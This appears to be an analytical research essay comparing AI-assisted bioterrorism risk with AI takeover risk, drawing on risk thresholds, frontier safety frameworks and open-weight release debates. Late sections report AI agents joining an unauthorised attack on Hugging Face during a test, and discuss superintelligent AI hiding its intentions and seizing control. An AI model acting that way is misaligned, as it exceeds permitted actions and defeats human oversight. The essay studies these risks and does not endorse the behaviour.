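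Natural epidemics don't provide a reliable baseline for extinction either. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits power laws to the worst years since 1500 and extrapolates to the death of everyone. The estimated chance of extinction is 0.08% a year if the fit uses all the years in which epidemics killed at least 1.3% of humanity, about one in a million if it uses only those in which they killed at least 7.3%, and 1.5 × 10^−34 if it uses only the two worst years. The post says that two years are too few to support such a low estimate. A reader replied that a curve with a cutoff fits the same data well and gives much lower probabilities for extreme events. Even if the fivefold multiple applied to extinction, it could add anything from practically nothing to 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk.

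## Does an increase matter more or less when the baseline is already unacceptable?

A high baseline can affect how people judge an increase as well as how large the increase is. Someone who thinks the risk was too high before AI might reason in five steps:

1. The existing risk is already higher than we should accept.
2. AI multiplies it.
3. Multiplying a high risk adds many deaths.
4. Because the risk is already over the limit, no tolerable margin is left to absorb those deaths.
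5. AI's increase is therefore worse than an equally large increase from a low baseline.

Steps 1 and 2 have to refer to the same risk. The fivefold or sevenfold increase from AI-assisted attackers applies to the risk of deliberate attacks, which is much smaller than the toll of all epidemics, an average of 2.36 million deaths a year that few people would call acceptable. Righetti estimates that lone attackers account for about 2,000 expected deaths a year, which he considers minor beside other public health problems. Someone could still find that number unacceptable, perhaps because they think murder is worse than bad luck, but they would need to argue for that.

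### If every expected death counts equally

Suppose AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year in one world and from 200,000 to 212,000 in another. Deaths rise sevenfold in the first and by 6% in the second, but AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year in both. If every death counts equally, these increases are equally bad and step 5 is false.

The baseline still matters if AI multiplies it, because a higher baseline then means more added deaths. A sevenfold increase from 200,000 deaths, for example, would add 1.2 million. But that total already reflects the high baseline, so giving those deaths extra weight because the baseline was high would count the baseline twice.

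Step 3 also depends on how AI raises the risk. AI multiplies the existing risk if it helps people who would have attacked anyway, but adds a mostly unrelated risk if it mainly creates new attackers. Righetti's model is closer to adding a new risk, because most of the increase comes from people without biology doctorates, who contributed very little to the risk before.

If AI multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, halving the baseline also halves the absolute increase from AI. In Righetti's model, better outbreak detection that halved the deaths in every epidemic would reduce expected deaths from 4,100 to 2,050 a year without AI and from 28,400 to 14,200 with it. Even with no change to any AI system, the expected deaths added by AI would fall from 24,300 to 12,150 a year.

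This works only if the measure affects attacks with and without AI equally. Suppose better vetting in laboratories halved the rate at which biology PhDs attempt attacks and affected nobody else. The baseline probability would fall by more than a third, from 0.16% to 0.10%, but the increase from AI would fall only from 0.98 to 0.92 percentage points.

### If there is a limit on acceptable risk

Step 4 relies on a different idea, that some risks are too high whatever their benefits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has tried to put numbers on this. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE treats risks in the lowest region as broadly acceptable. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided operators keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE rules out activities in the top region whatever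 their benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.

HSE combines a fixed limit on risk with a comparison of costs and benefits because it sees problems with using either alone. A fixed limit can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, while comparing costs and benefits sets no upper bound on risk.

HSE sets the lower boundary for a member of the public at a one in a million chance of death a year. It sets the upper boundary at 100 in a million for risks that society imposes on people in its wider interest. We can compare expected deaths with these boundaries by dividing them by the world's population.

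| Source of risk | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers without the new AI capabilities, median | 2,000 | 0.2 in a million |
| Lone attackers with them, median | 14,000 | 1.7 in a million |
| Lone attackers without them, mean | 8,000 | 1 in a million |
| Lone attackers with them, mean | 58,000 | 7 in a million |
| All epidemics, average since 1900 | 2.36 million | 290 in a million |

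By this standard, the baseline risk from lone attackers is broadly acceptable, or on the boundary if we use the mean. AI moves it into the tolerable region, but even the mean with AI is only about one-fourteenth of the upper limit. Only the total for all epidemics is above that limit, which HSE designed for work activities, not for natural hazards.

Another HSE criterion, for accidents that kill many people at once, leads to the opposite conclusion. Under it, an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) a year. Righetti's baseline for an attack with more than 10,000 deaths is 0.15%, which is over seven times this limit for an event at least 200 times as deadly. If we keep probability times deaths constant, the limit for 10,000 deaths is one in a million a year, and the baseline is 1,500 times that limit.

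The two criteria disagree because a rare disaster can kill thousands of people while adding very little to anyone's personal risk. HSE doesn't judge a risk by its average alone. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, but HSE still took firm action, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

But the 50-death criterion is a poor fit for bioterrorism. HSE derived it from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. It also isn't a strict legal limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes a policy of asking operators to adopt affordable measures voluntarily rather than enforcing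 reductions in purely societal risks.

The criterion also applies to a single site, not to a country or the world. If a country had 100 sites exactly at the limit, it would have about a 2% chance each year of an accident with 50 or more deaths, even though every site met the criterion. So we can't use it to show that the world's total risk of bioterrorism is too high.

One AI model is a closer equivalent to one industrial site. If a single model without safeguards raised the yearly probability of an epidemic attack by the 0.9 percentage points in Righetti's scenario, that increase alone would be 45 times HSE's limit, for a much deadlier event. This is a better argument against releasing such a model than the five-step argument, because it works even if the baseline is acceptable. But it depends on the 0.9-point figure being right, and no published trial has found the rise in laboratory success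 on which that figure is based.

If the world's total risk were already above a strict limit, that limit would rule out any avoidable addition, whether it was 12 extra deaths a year or 12,000. The size of AI's increase would then no longer matter, which is a strange result for an argument meant to show that the size matters more. The same limit would also rule out opening a virology laboratory or training more biologists if either added any risk.

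HSE expects operators in the tolerable region to keep reducing risks where they reasonably can, so an avoidable risk needs a justification even if the baseline is low. This also conflicts with step 4, which assumes that people may add risk until they reach a limit.

A more workable version of the limit would require a company that adds to an excessive risk to reduce it by at least as much elsewhere, for example by paying for outbreak detection. The total risk would not rise, and useful activities could continue. But the company would have to show that the reduction was real, and some people would object to letting it pay to expose others to a greater risk of attack.

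### The limits for AI companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when severe risks from their models would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise including a margin of safety and comparing each increase in risk with a suitable base case. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The companies haven't drawn clear lines yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on whether outsiders could verify their stated tolerance for risk, and all scored below 25%.

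The table compares HSE's criterion with two definitions that apply to AI.

| Standard | Purpose | Severity | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion | Judging accidents at one major industrial site | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Deciding which AI risks need special safeguards | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |
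| California's SB 53 | Deciding which risks developers must manage and report on | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None given |

Righetti concludes that his AI scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm because 14,000 expected deaths a year are "thousands". But the 2,000 expected deaths a year in his baseline are also "thousands", so on this reading the harm was already severe without AI. If the definition instead refers to deaths in a single event, every attack in his model qualifies, since each kills more than 10,000 people. On either reading, the definition specifies what kind of harm to take seriously but not how likely that harm has to be.

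OpenAI adopted this definition in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The definition may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The word "material" makes likelihood relevant, but people can disagree about whether a 0.1% chance is material.

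According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, and New York's RAISE Act apply to risks that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to managing risk, and that each violation of their own framework can cost them up to $1 million.

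SB 53 covers risks that a company's own model might contribute to, so a high baseline doesn't change which risks the company has to address. The law's threshold of 50 deaths isn't a limit on how many deaths are allowed. An epidemic attack would exceed that threshold by so much that it doesn't help us decide how much risk to accept.

### When rivals' models already pose the risk

AI companies can also use a high existing risk as a reason to release a model. If people can already get dangerous help elsewhere, one more source may make little difference. In a 2024 paper on open models, Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging a model by its marginal risk compared with existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids counting information against a model when anyone could find it elsewhere.

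How much a new AI model adds to an already high bioterrorism risk depends on where that risk comes from. If it comes from other models that give the same help, the new model is a substitute for them and adds little. If it comes from would-be attackers whom no available tool has helped much, the new model could multiply it. We can't tell which is the case from the high baseline alone.

Several developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Google DeepMind compared its models with widely available ones, and a revision of its framework let it cite a small increase relative to competitors to support a release. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the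 risk would then be small. That wording appears to come from the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms the situation has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, checks that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

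Companies don't always follow their rivals. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it is holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

### How small increases add up

Four successive models that each raise the risk by half can together raise it fivefold, and a much stricter limit on each increase would only slow this down. Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. Starting from 0.3%, the yearly probability could reach 1.5% after 17 releases without any company breaking the rule. If five companies each released a model every three months, this would take less than a year.

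One solution is to measure every release against the same starting point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does this by defining the harm from AI as total harm with AI minus total harm without it. If companies were together allowed to at most double the risk from its level without AI, the eighth release in the example would exceed the limit. Its developer could fairly complain that rivals had already used up most of the allowance and that its model added only 10%.

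Comparing models with each other can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either one alone would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic attack from 0.15% to 1.05%. If the second model adds nothing once the first is available, each company can truthfully say that withholding its model would prevent nothing. Each model's marginal risk is zero, yet withholding both would prevent an increase of 0.9 percentage points.

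The companies recognise the problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind saying that its measures protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. An outside rule for every developer would address this better than one company's promise, because no company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

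### Would withholding one model help?

If an equally dangerous model is available, withholding another prevents few deaths and may deprive people of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. For a single company that can't influence its rivals, these points are a good reply to the argument that it should give up a useful model because the baseline risk is already unacceptable.

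However, equally capable models aren't always equally dangerous. A rival's model might be available only through a service that blocks harmful requests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the form of release as a separate factor in expected harm, since people can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and remove its protections. A company therefore can't justify releasing a model's weights by pointing to an equally capable model behind strong safeguards.

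Adding another safeguarded model can increase the risk too. Suppose each company's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing to stop a particular attacker, and these chances are independent. If the attacker tries every model, the chance that at least one company's safeguards fail is 10% with one company, 19% with two and 41% with five. If the safeguards share weaknesses, extra models add less risk.

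Delaying a model's release has some value even if a rival will eventually catch up. If releasing the model would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, and no equivalent would otherwise appear for six months, waiting those six months would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths. It would also give others time to improve their defences. If an equivalent is already freely available, waiting achieves almost nothing, so a company needs evidence about what is available now, not just a prediction that somebody will release something similar.

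### AI safeguards or general biosecurity

A government that thinks the baseline is too high has a reason to spend money on measures that work with or without AI. CSET warns that focusing only on AI could distract from older gaps in biosecurity. It recommends several layers of protection, including monitoring certain physical materials, screening orders for synthetic DNA and training researchers in biosafety. It notes that a biological design made with AI is a digital prediction until somebody produces it, so controls on physical work can stop a dangerous project whether or not it involves AI.

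If AI multiplies the baseline risk by m, a general measure that halves the whole risk prevents m/(m − 1) times as many deaths as an AI safeguard that halves only the part AI adds.

| AI multiplies the risk by | Deaths the general measure prevents for each death the AI safeguard prevents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 1.17 |

The baseline doesn't appear in this formula because doubling it would double the benefits of both measures. A high baseline therefore favours general biosecurity only if AI's multiple is low or if AI adds a fixed number of deaths. If AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, the general measure prevents 1.17 times as many deaths as the safeguard at a baseline of 2,000 deaths a year, and nearly 18 times as many at a baseline of 200,000.

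Uncertainty about how much AI multiplies the risk is a reason to favour the general measure. If the multiple could be anything from 1.1 to 7, the benefit of the AI safeguard varies 60-fold across that range, while the benefit of the general measure varies only about sixfold. General measures also work if someone uses an open-weight model without safeguards.

But halving the whole risk could cost far more than halving AI's part. An AI company may be able to add a filter within months, while a worldwide system for detecting outbreaks could take years to build. If the fivefold or sevenfold estimates are right, most of the risk comes from AI, and a cheap filter could easily be the better investment. If the multiple is closer to the 1.1 that the laboratory trial suggests for novices, general measures could be the better investment even if they cost much more.

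Outbreak detection would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Reducing deaths from natural epidemics by 1% would save between 2,400 and 23,600 lives a year, depending on the estimate of their toll. In Righetti's main scenario, halving AI's increase in bioterrorism risk would save about 6,000. DNA screening can't prevent a natural epidemic, so the case for it depends much more on the risk of deliberate attacks.

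Righetti similarly wants governments to weigh deaths from AI-assisted attacks against other priorities, including natural pandemics and global health. But AI safeguards and general measures don't necessarily compete for the same money. An AI company can pay for its own filters while a government pays for outbreak detection. Asking the company to pay for filters makes sense if they prevent enough harm to justify their cost, even if the government should spend its own money elsewhere.

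The benefits of an AI safeguard and a general measure overlap, so we can't add them together. With Righetti's central values, a safeguard that halved the increase in risk from AI would prevent about 12,150 deaths a year on its own. If a general measure had already halved every part of the risk, the same safeguard would prevent about 6,075.

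## How large is bioterrorism beside the other catastrophic risks from AI?

People who warn about AI often use bioweapons as their main example. This led a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, to ask how much of the catastrophic risk from AI is biological. The answer matters to donors and researchers choosing between making AI safe and preventing epidemics. The user estimated almost half, based on forecasts from Metaculus, but found this suspiciously high.

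The forecasts can't support that answer. Metaculus asks separately how likely each of several risks is to cause a global catastrophe, and the answers added up to 132%. The user supposed that the extra 32 points were catastrophes with two causes, such as a pandemic someone starts with AI's help, and guessed that about half of biology's 27% overlapped with AI.

But forecasts can add up to more than 100% even when the outcomes don't overlap. Suppose three people each forecast a different candidate's chance of winning an election, and each answers 44%. The total is 132%, although only one candidate can win. The Metaculus questions were also answered by different people. Even if overlap explained the whole excess, some of that overlap could be between AI and nuclear war, and we can't tell from the forecasts how much.

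The 27% is the chance that biology would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, reports that Metaculus then put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 38%, and the chance that AI would be its cause at 46%. Multiplying the two gives about a 17% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The same calculation gives about 10% for biology.

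### Counting by cause or by weapon

Replies on the forum put the overlap between AI risk and biological risk anywhere from almost none to almost all. One person thought it was nearly 100% for the near and medium term, because a pathogen seemed to be the only plausible way for an AI system to kill everyone. They expected molecule-sized machines to be at least 60 years away, and thought nuclear weapons were an unlikely route because people have to launch them.

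Someone who works on biological risk disagreed, arguing that few groups could use AI to make better bioweapons and that a disease ten times worse than natural ones was very implausible. A far more capable AI system would have so many ways to defeat us that blocking one would hardly matter. Another reply compared this to playing chess against a world champion, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you.

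These people were partly answering different questions. Some addressed how often a pathogen would be the weapon, and others how often a human attacker would be the cause. The answers can differ because an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, could involve a pathogen without any terrorist.

In an invented example, the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Takeover by an AI system accounts for 8 percentage points, people who use AI to cause an epidemic for 1, and everything else for 1. The AI system uses a pathogen in half of the takeovers.

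| What counts as biological | Percentage points | Share of AI catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only epidemics that people cause with AI's help | 1 | 10% |
| Any AI catastrophe that involves a pathogen | 5 | 50% |

Both shares are correct, but only the 10% share describes bioterrorism. Adding the 5 points for pathogens to the 8 for takeover and the 1 for everything else would give a total of 14% instead of 10%, because half of the takeovers would be counted twice.

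The overlap also affects how much biological defences can achieve. Perfect defences would remove all 5 points if an AI system had no other way to take over, but only 1 if it could use another method.

To avoid double counting, the 2023 contest entry put every AI catastrophe into one of two groups, loss of control or everything else, and it counted mixed cases as loss of control. Assuming that developers create AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do any economically valuable mental task as well as a professional) by 2070, it gave a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one from everything else.

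The second group includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war, permanent dictatorship and other harms from AI under human control. If we accept these figures, human misuse of biology makes up at most about half of the existential risk from AI, and probably much less. But the split comes from the writers' guesses. They started from Metaculus's forecast for an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", and forecasters might not have counted a terrorist who successfully used an obedient chatbot as an AI failure. David Manheim commented that early detection, quarantine and vaccines would still work against a pandemic that began with AI's help.

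### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has compared bioterrorism and takeover more directly. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, from June 2025, he considers open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody released the weights and companies protected their models with strong safeguards.

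He says that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and that the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But a rise of 0.1 percentage points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points.

A heavier tail could also account for the difference. Suppose the annual chance of a pandemic rises by 0.15 percentage points, and nine in ten of the extra pandemics kill 30 million people while one in ten kills 400 million. The average toll is then 67 million, which gives about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States, but he doesn't quantify either effect.

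Greenblatt's total is about eight times the 12,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti gets using medians, but only about twice the roughly 50,000 that Righetti's ranges imply using means. They disagree more about how many extra epidemics there would be and how deadly each would be. Righetti's scenario raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, so his 12,000 extra deaths a year equal roughly 1.4 million per extra epidemic. Greenblatt expects fewer extra epidemics, each about 20 times as deadly.

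In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for help with biological weapons. His estimate is far below a quarter of 100,000 deaths a year, which would be 25,000, because he counted only the deaths this release would add when other developers' models were also available. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer. Readers replied that the model was weaker than its test scores suggested, and he agreed that this was plausible.

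The two estimates therefore measure different things, one the risk from all models of a certain ability and the other the marginal risk of a single release. The estimate of 100,000 also depends on models significantly helping amateurs. Greenblatt wrote before the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit on its main measure.

### Why he doesn't campaign against open-weight models

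Greenblatt would oppose the releases if he considered only bioterrorism. He values each death at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for wider economic damage, so he puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output, and he doubts that they do.

But he thinks far more people will die later because of much more powerful AI. He puts the chance of AI takeover at about 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. That is about 1.6 billion people, or 16,000 years of deaths at 100,000 a year.

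Greenblatt argues that open-weight models make AI takeover less likely, because researchers outside the big companies can retrain them and study their inner workings, and because the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism.

If the releases caused 100,000 extra deaths a year for five years, they would only have to reduce the 1.6 billion expected deaths by one part in 3,200 to save as many people as they killed, which is 500,000.

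But an equally small increase in takeover risk would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he thinks is probably bad. Nobody can measure a change of one part in 3,200 in the chance of a future takeover, so his conclusion depends mainly on his judgement that open weights reduce takeover risk on net, and very little on the estimate of 100,000 deaths.

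He doesn't endorse the releases. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that released such a model without a legitimate outside decision would be acting aggressively. He advises people who worry most about takeover to press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models honestly and support better screening of DNA orders, rather than campaign for or against the releases. He also wants developers to remove virology from the training data of open-weight models, which he guesses could cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

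Several developments would change his mind. He expects open weights to become harmful once AI can speed up AI research by perhaps half, or copy itself and survive without human help. The case against release would also be stronger if AI could help invent new biological weapons. Open weights would add much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models.

### Objections to his conclusion

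One reader objected that safety researchers mostly use small open-weight models and rarely the largest. Small models reach dangerous levels of ability later, the reader argued, so the world could have most of the research benefit without releasing the most capable models. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use fairly large models and will probably use larger ones in future. If the reader is right, the main benefit in Greenblatt's calculation is much smaller, though releasing the models might still raise public awareness.

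Another reader thought Greenblatt had overestimated the number of serious attackers, since terrorists rarely try the many cheap ways to cause enormous damage without biology. Greenblatt answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability as low as his. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low.

Releasing a model also imposes the deaths on people who never agreed to the release. Greenblatt suggests that a body such as a citizens' assembly should decide, which would partly address this problem, but no such body exists. Developers currently make the decision themselves, and they benefit commercially from releasing their models.

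The blogger Scott Alexander is also neutral about open weights, but for a different reason, which he gives in his 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has begun. He argues that people have to act against an AI takeover in advance, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Bioterrorism, he argues, will probably give a warning, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments will ban open-weight models as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills even two people.

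Doubling the effectiveness of anthrax letters might raise the deaths from one to two, but doubling the effectiveness of an epidemic attack mostly means doubling the chance that it works. The first sign of this increased risk could therefore be a pandemic.

Small warning attacks are also rare. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents on the list, which covers 1972 to 2014, killed anyone. At that rate, the chance of a fatal attack in any two years is about 5%, or 9% if AI doubled the frequency. Alexander mentions that AI might improve too fast for a warning to come first, but he expects it to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. He also thinks AI-assisted hacking alone would alarm governments. Hacking seems more likely than a small bioterrorist attack to provide the warning, since hackers attack every day.

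### Does takeover really outrank bioterrorism?

Greenblatt's 30% is a subjective estimate, of the kind that a source quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as people's "gut feeling". According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, people who reviewed philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 model of AI takeover gave estimates that differed about a millionfold, even though they used his framework.

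The evidence on bioterrorism and on AI takeover is weak in different ways. We have records of past bioterrorist attacks and a laboratory trial, but no example of a terrorist epidemic. No AI takeover has happened, so we can't calculate a rate from past cases, but researchers can study how AI systems behave when they escape restrictions. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. That makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, although attacking one company is very far from taking over the world.

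AI takeover can rank above bioterrorism even if it is much less likely than Greenblatt estimates, because it could kill so many people. The table assumes that a takeover would kill half of humanity, or 4.1 billion people, and shows how likely a takeover would have to be over ten years to match the expected deaths from bioterrorism.

| Estimate of deaths AI adds through bioterrorism | Expected deaths over ten years | Matching chance of takeover over ten years |
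|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 100,000 a year | 1 million | 1 in 4,100 |
| Righetti using means, about 50,000 a year | 500,000 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Righetti using medians, 12,000 a year | 120,000 | 1 in 34,000 |

Someone who thinks takeover is less likely than these figures should rank bioterrorism higher. Many people would give takeover a lower probability because they regard it as science fiction. But assigning it a very low probability requires a strong argument, as does assigning one to extinction from engineered pathogens. However, even a tiny probability needs evidence, because multiplying it by billions of deaths can make it dominate any comparison.

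One way to rank the risks without forecasting either is to consider motives. Very few people want to kill everyone, so on this argument more than 90% of AI's existential risk comes from losing control by accident. A biological catastrophe on that scale would have to be deliberate. If deliberate AI catastrophes are at least as likely as deliberate biological ones, AI's total existential risk must be more than ten times biology's. For example, a 1% chance of a deliberate biological catastrophe would imply a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe.

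The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the 90% figure, which is itself a judgement about how likely takeover is compared with misuse. A biological catastrophe also may not have to be deliberate, since a weapons programme could have an accident. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, the catastrophe would count on both sides of the comparison.

### Which could come first

In AI-assisted bioterrorism, a human attacker supplies the goal and does the physical work, so the AI doesn't need to be able to act alone for months or resist being shut down. An AI takeover would need a much more capable system. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems unable to cause a loss of control.

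The ranking can therefore change with the time period. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in the next two years is 1 in 100,000, and a takeover would kill half of humanity. The expected death toll would be 41,000. If open-weight models that significantly help amateurs were already available, Greenblatt's estimate would imply 200,000 deaths from bioterrorism over those two years, about five times as many. Over 30 years, takeover could still be by far the larger risk.

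Alexander argues that preparing for superintelligent AI could take years of research, in which case people have to start long before the danger arrives. Many biological defences also take years to build, so there is a case for starting early on both rather than automatically working on the nearer danger first.

The speed of AI progress affects biological risk and the risk of AI takeover in opposite ways. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will speed up biology in general before it becomes powerful enough to prevent misuse. Slower progress would lengthen the dangerous period in between, but it would also give people more time to learn how to control AI. Biological risk would then be lowest if progress is very fast, which is also when takeover is most likely.

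The post is about pathogens that could kill everyone, but the same reasoning applies to smaller epidemics. Critics replied that AI could speed up defences too, and that developers could direct it towards monitoring for outbreaks. If they are right, slow progress might not raise biological risk much. Still, someone who expects gradual progress has reason to give bioterrorism a larger share of the total risk than someone who expects a sudden leap.

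### If future generations count

The gap between takeover and ordinary bioterrorism widens if we value people not yet born. A pandemic that killed 30 million people would leave 99.6% of humanity alive, and its effect on the distant future would probably be small. A takeover could permanently end human influence over that future, even if some people survived.

The comparison is closer for engineered pathogens that might cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century and a 1 in 30 chance from engineered pandemics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a forecast from the 2022 tournament that gave a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. The tournament's biorisk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens, which may include pathogens released by an AI system.

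AI-assisted lone attackers account for at most a small part of these pathogen estimates, so they rank much further below takeover by extinction risk than the threefold gap suggests.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" were both among the five most severe. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards, the highest figure among the top few risks. But neither category isolates biology, and according to a footnote, an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. A purely financial loss of more than $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe.

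The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Either the experts were very pessimistic or they often counted the same events under several risks. Because the risks may overlap, we can't find biology's share by dividing its percentage by the total.

Another problem, raised in a comment on the forum summary *Prioritizing risks from AI*, is that AI is becoming part of almost everything, so experts may associate it with disasters that would have been about as likely without it. They might count an epidemic as an AI catastrophe because the attacker had asked a chatbot a few questions, even if the attacker would have succeeded anyway. To estimate what AI adds, we would need the same experts' forecasts for a world without it.

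AI companies now compare some of these risks themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its own models that covered misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not above "low".

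The biological rating rose because Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious finding in the report, although most press coverage was about misalignment. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months. Contractors are probably much less likely than the general public to include a terrorist, so the gap may have added very little risk. But estimates such as Greenblatt's compare open-weight models with company models that have strong safeguards, and those safeguards can fail without the company knowing.

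Two risks with the same rating can differ greatly in size, since a word like "low" could cover anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) says that Anthropic used a more formal model for misalignment than for biological weapons. The ratings also cover only Anthropic's models over a few months, when an AI takeover may have been impossible but a chatbot could already have helped an attacker. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company considered both the absolute risk and how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models, two questions that people often confuse.

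### A smaller risk can still deserve more effort

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, put existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025). She still thought many people with general skills should move from AI safety to biosecurity, because biosecurity has fewer people working on it and many useful projects ready to start.

With middle values of 25% for AI and 2% for biology, a project that removed a third of the biological risk would lower total existential risk by about 0.7 percentage points. A project on AI would have to remove only 2.7% of AI's risk to achieve the same reduction, but that could be harder if nobody knows how to do it. Lone attackers may account for less than half of the biological risk in her estimate, but better outbreak detection would help against them too.
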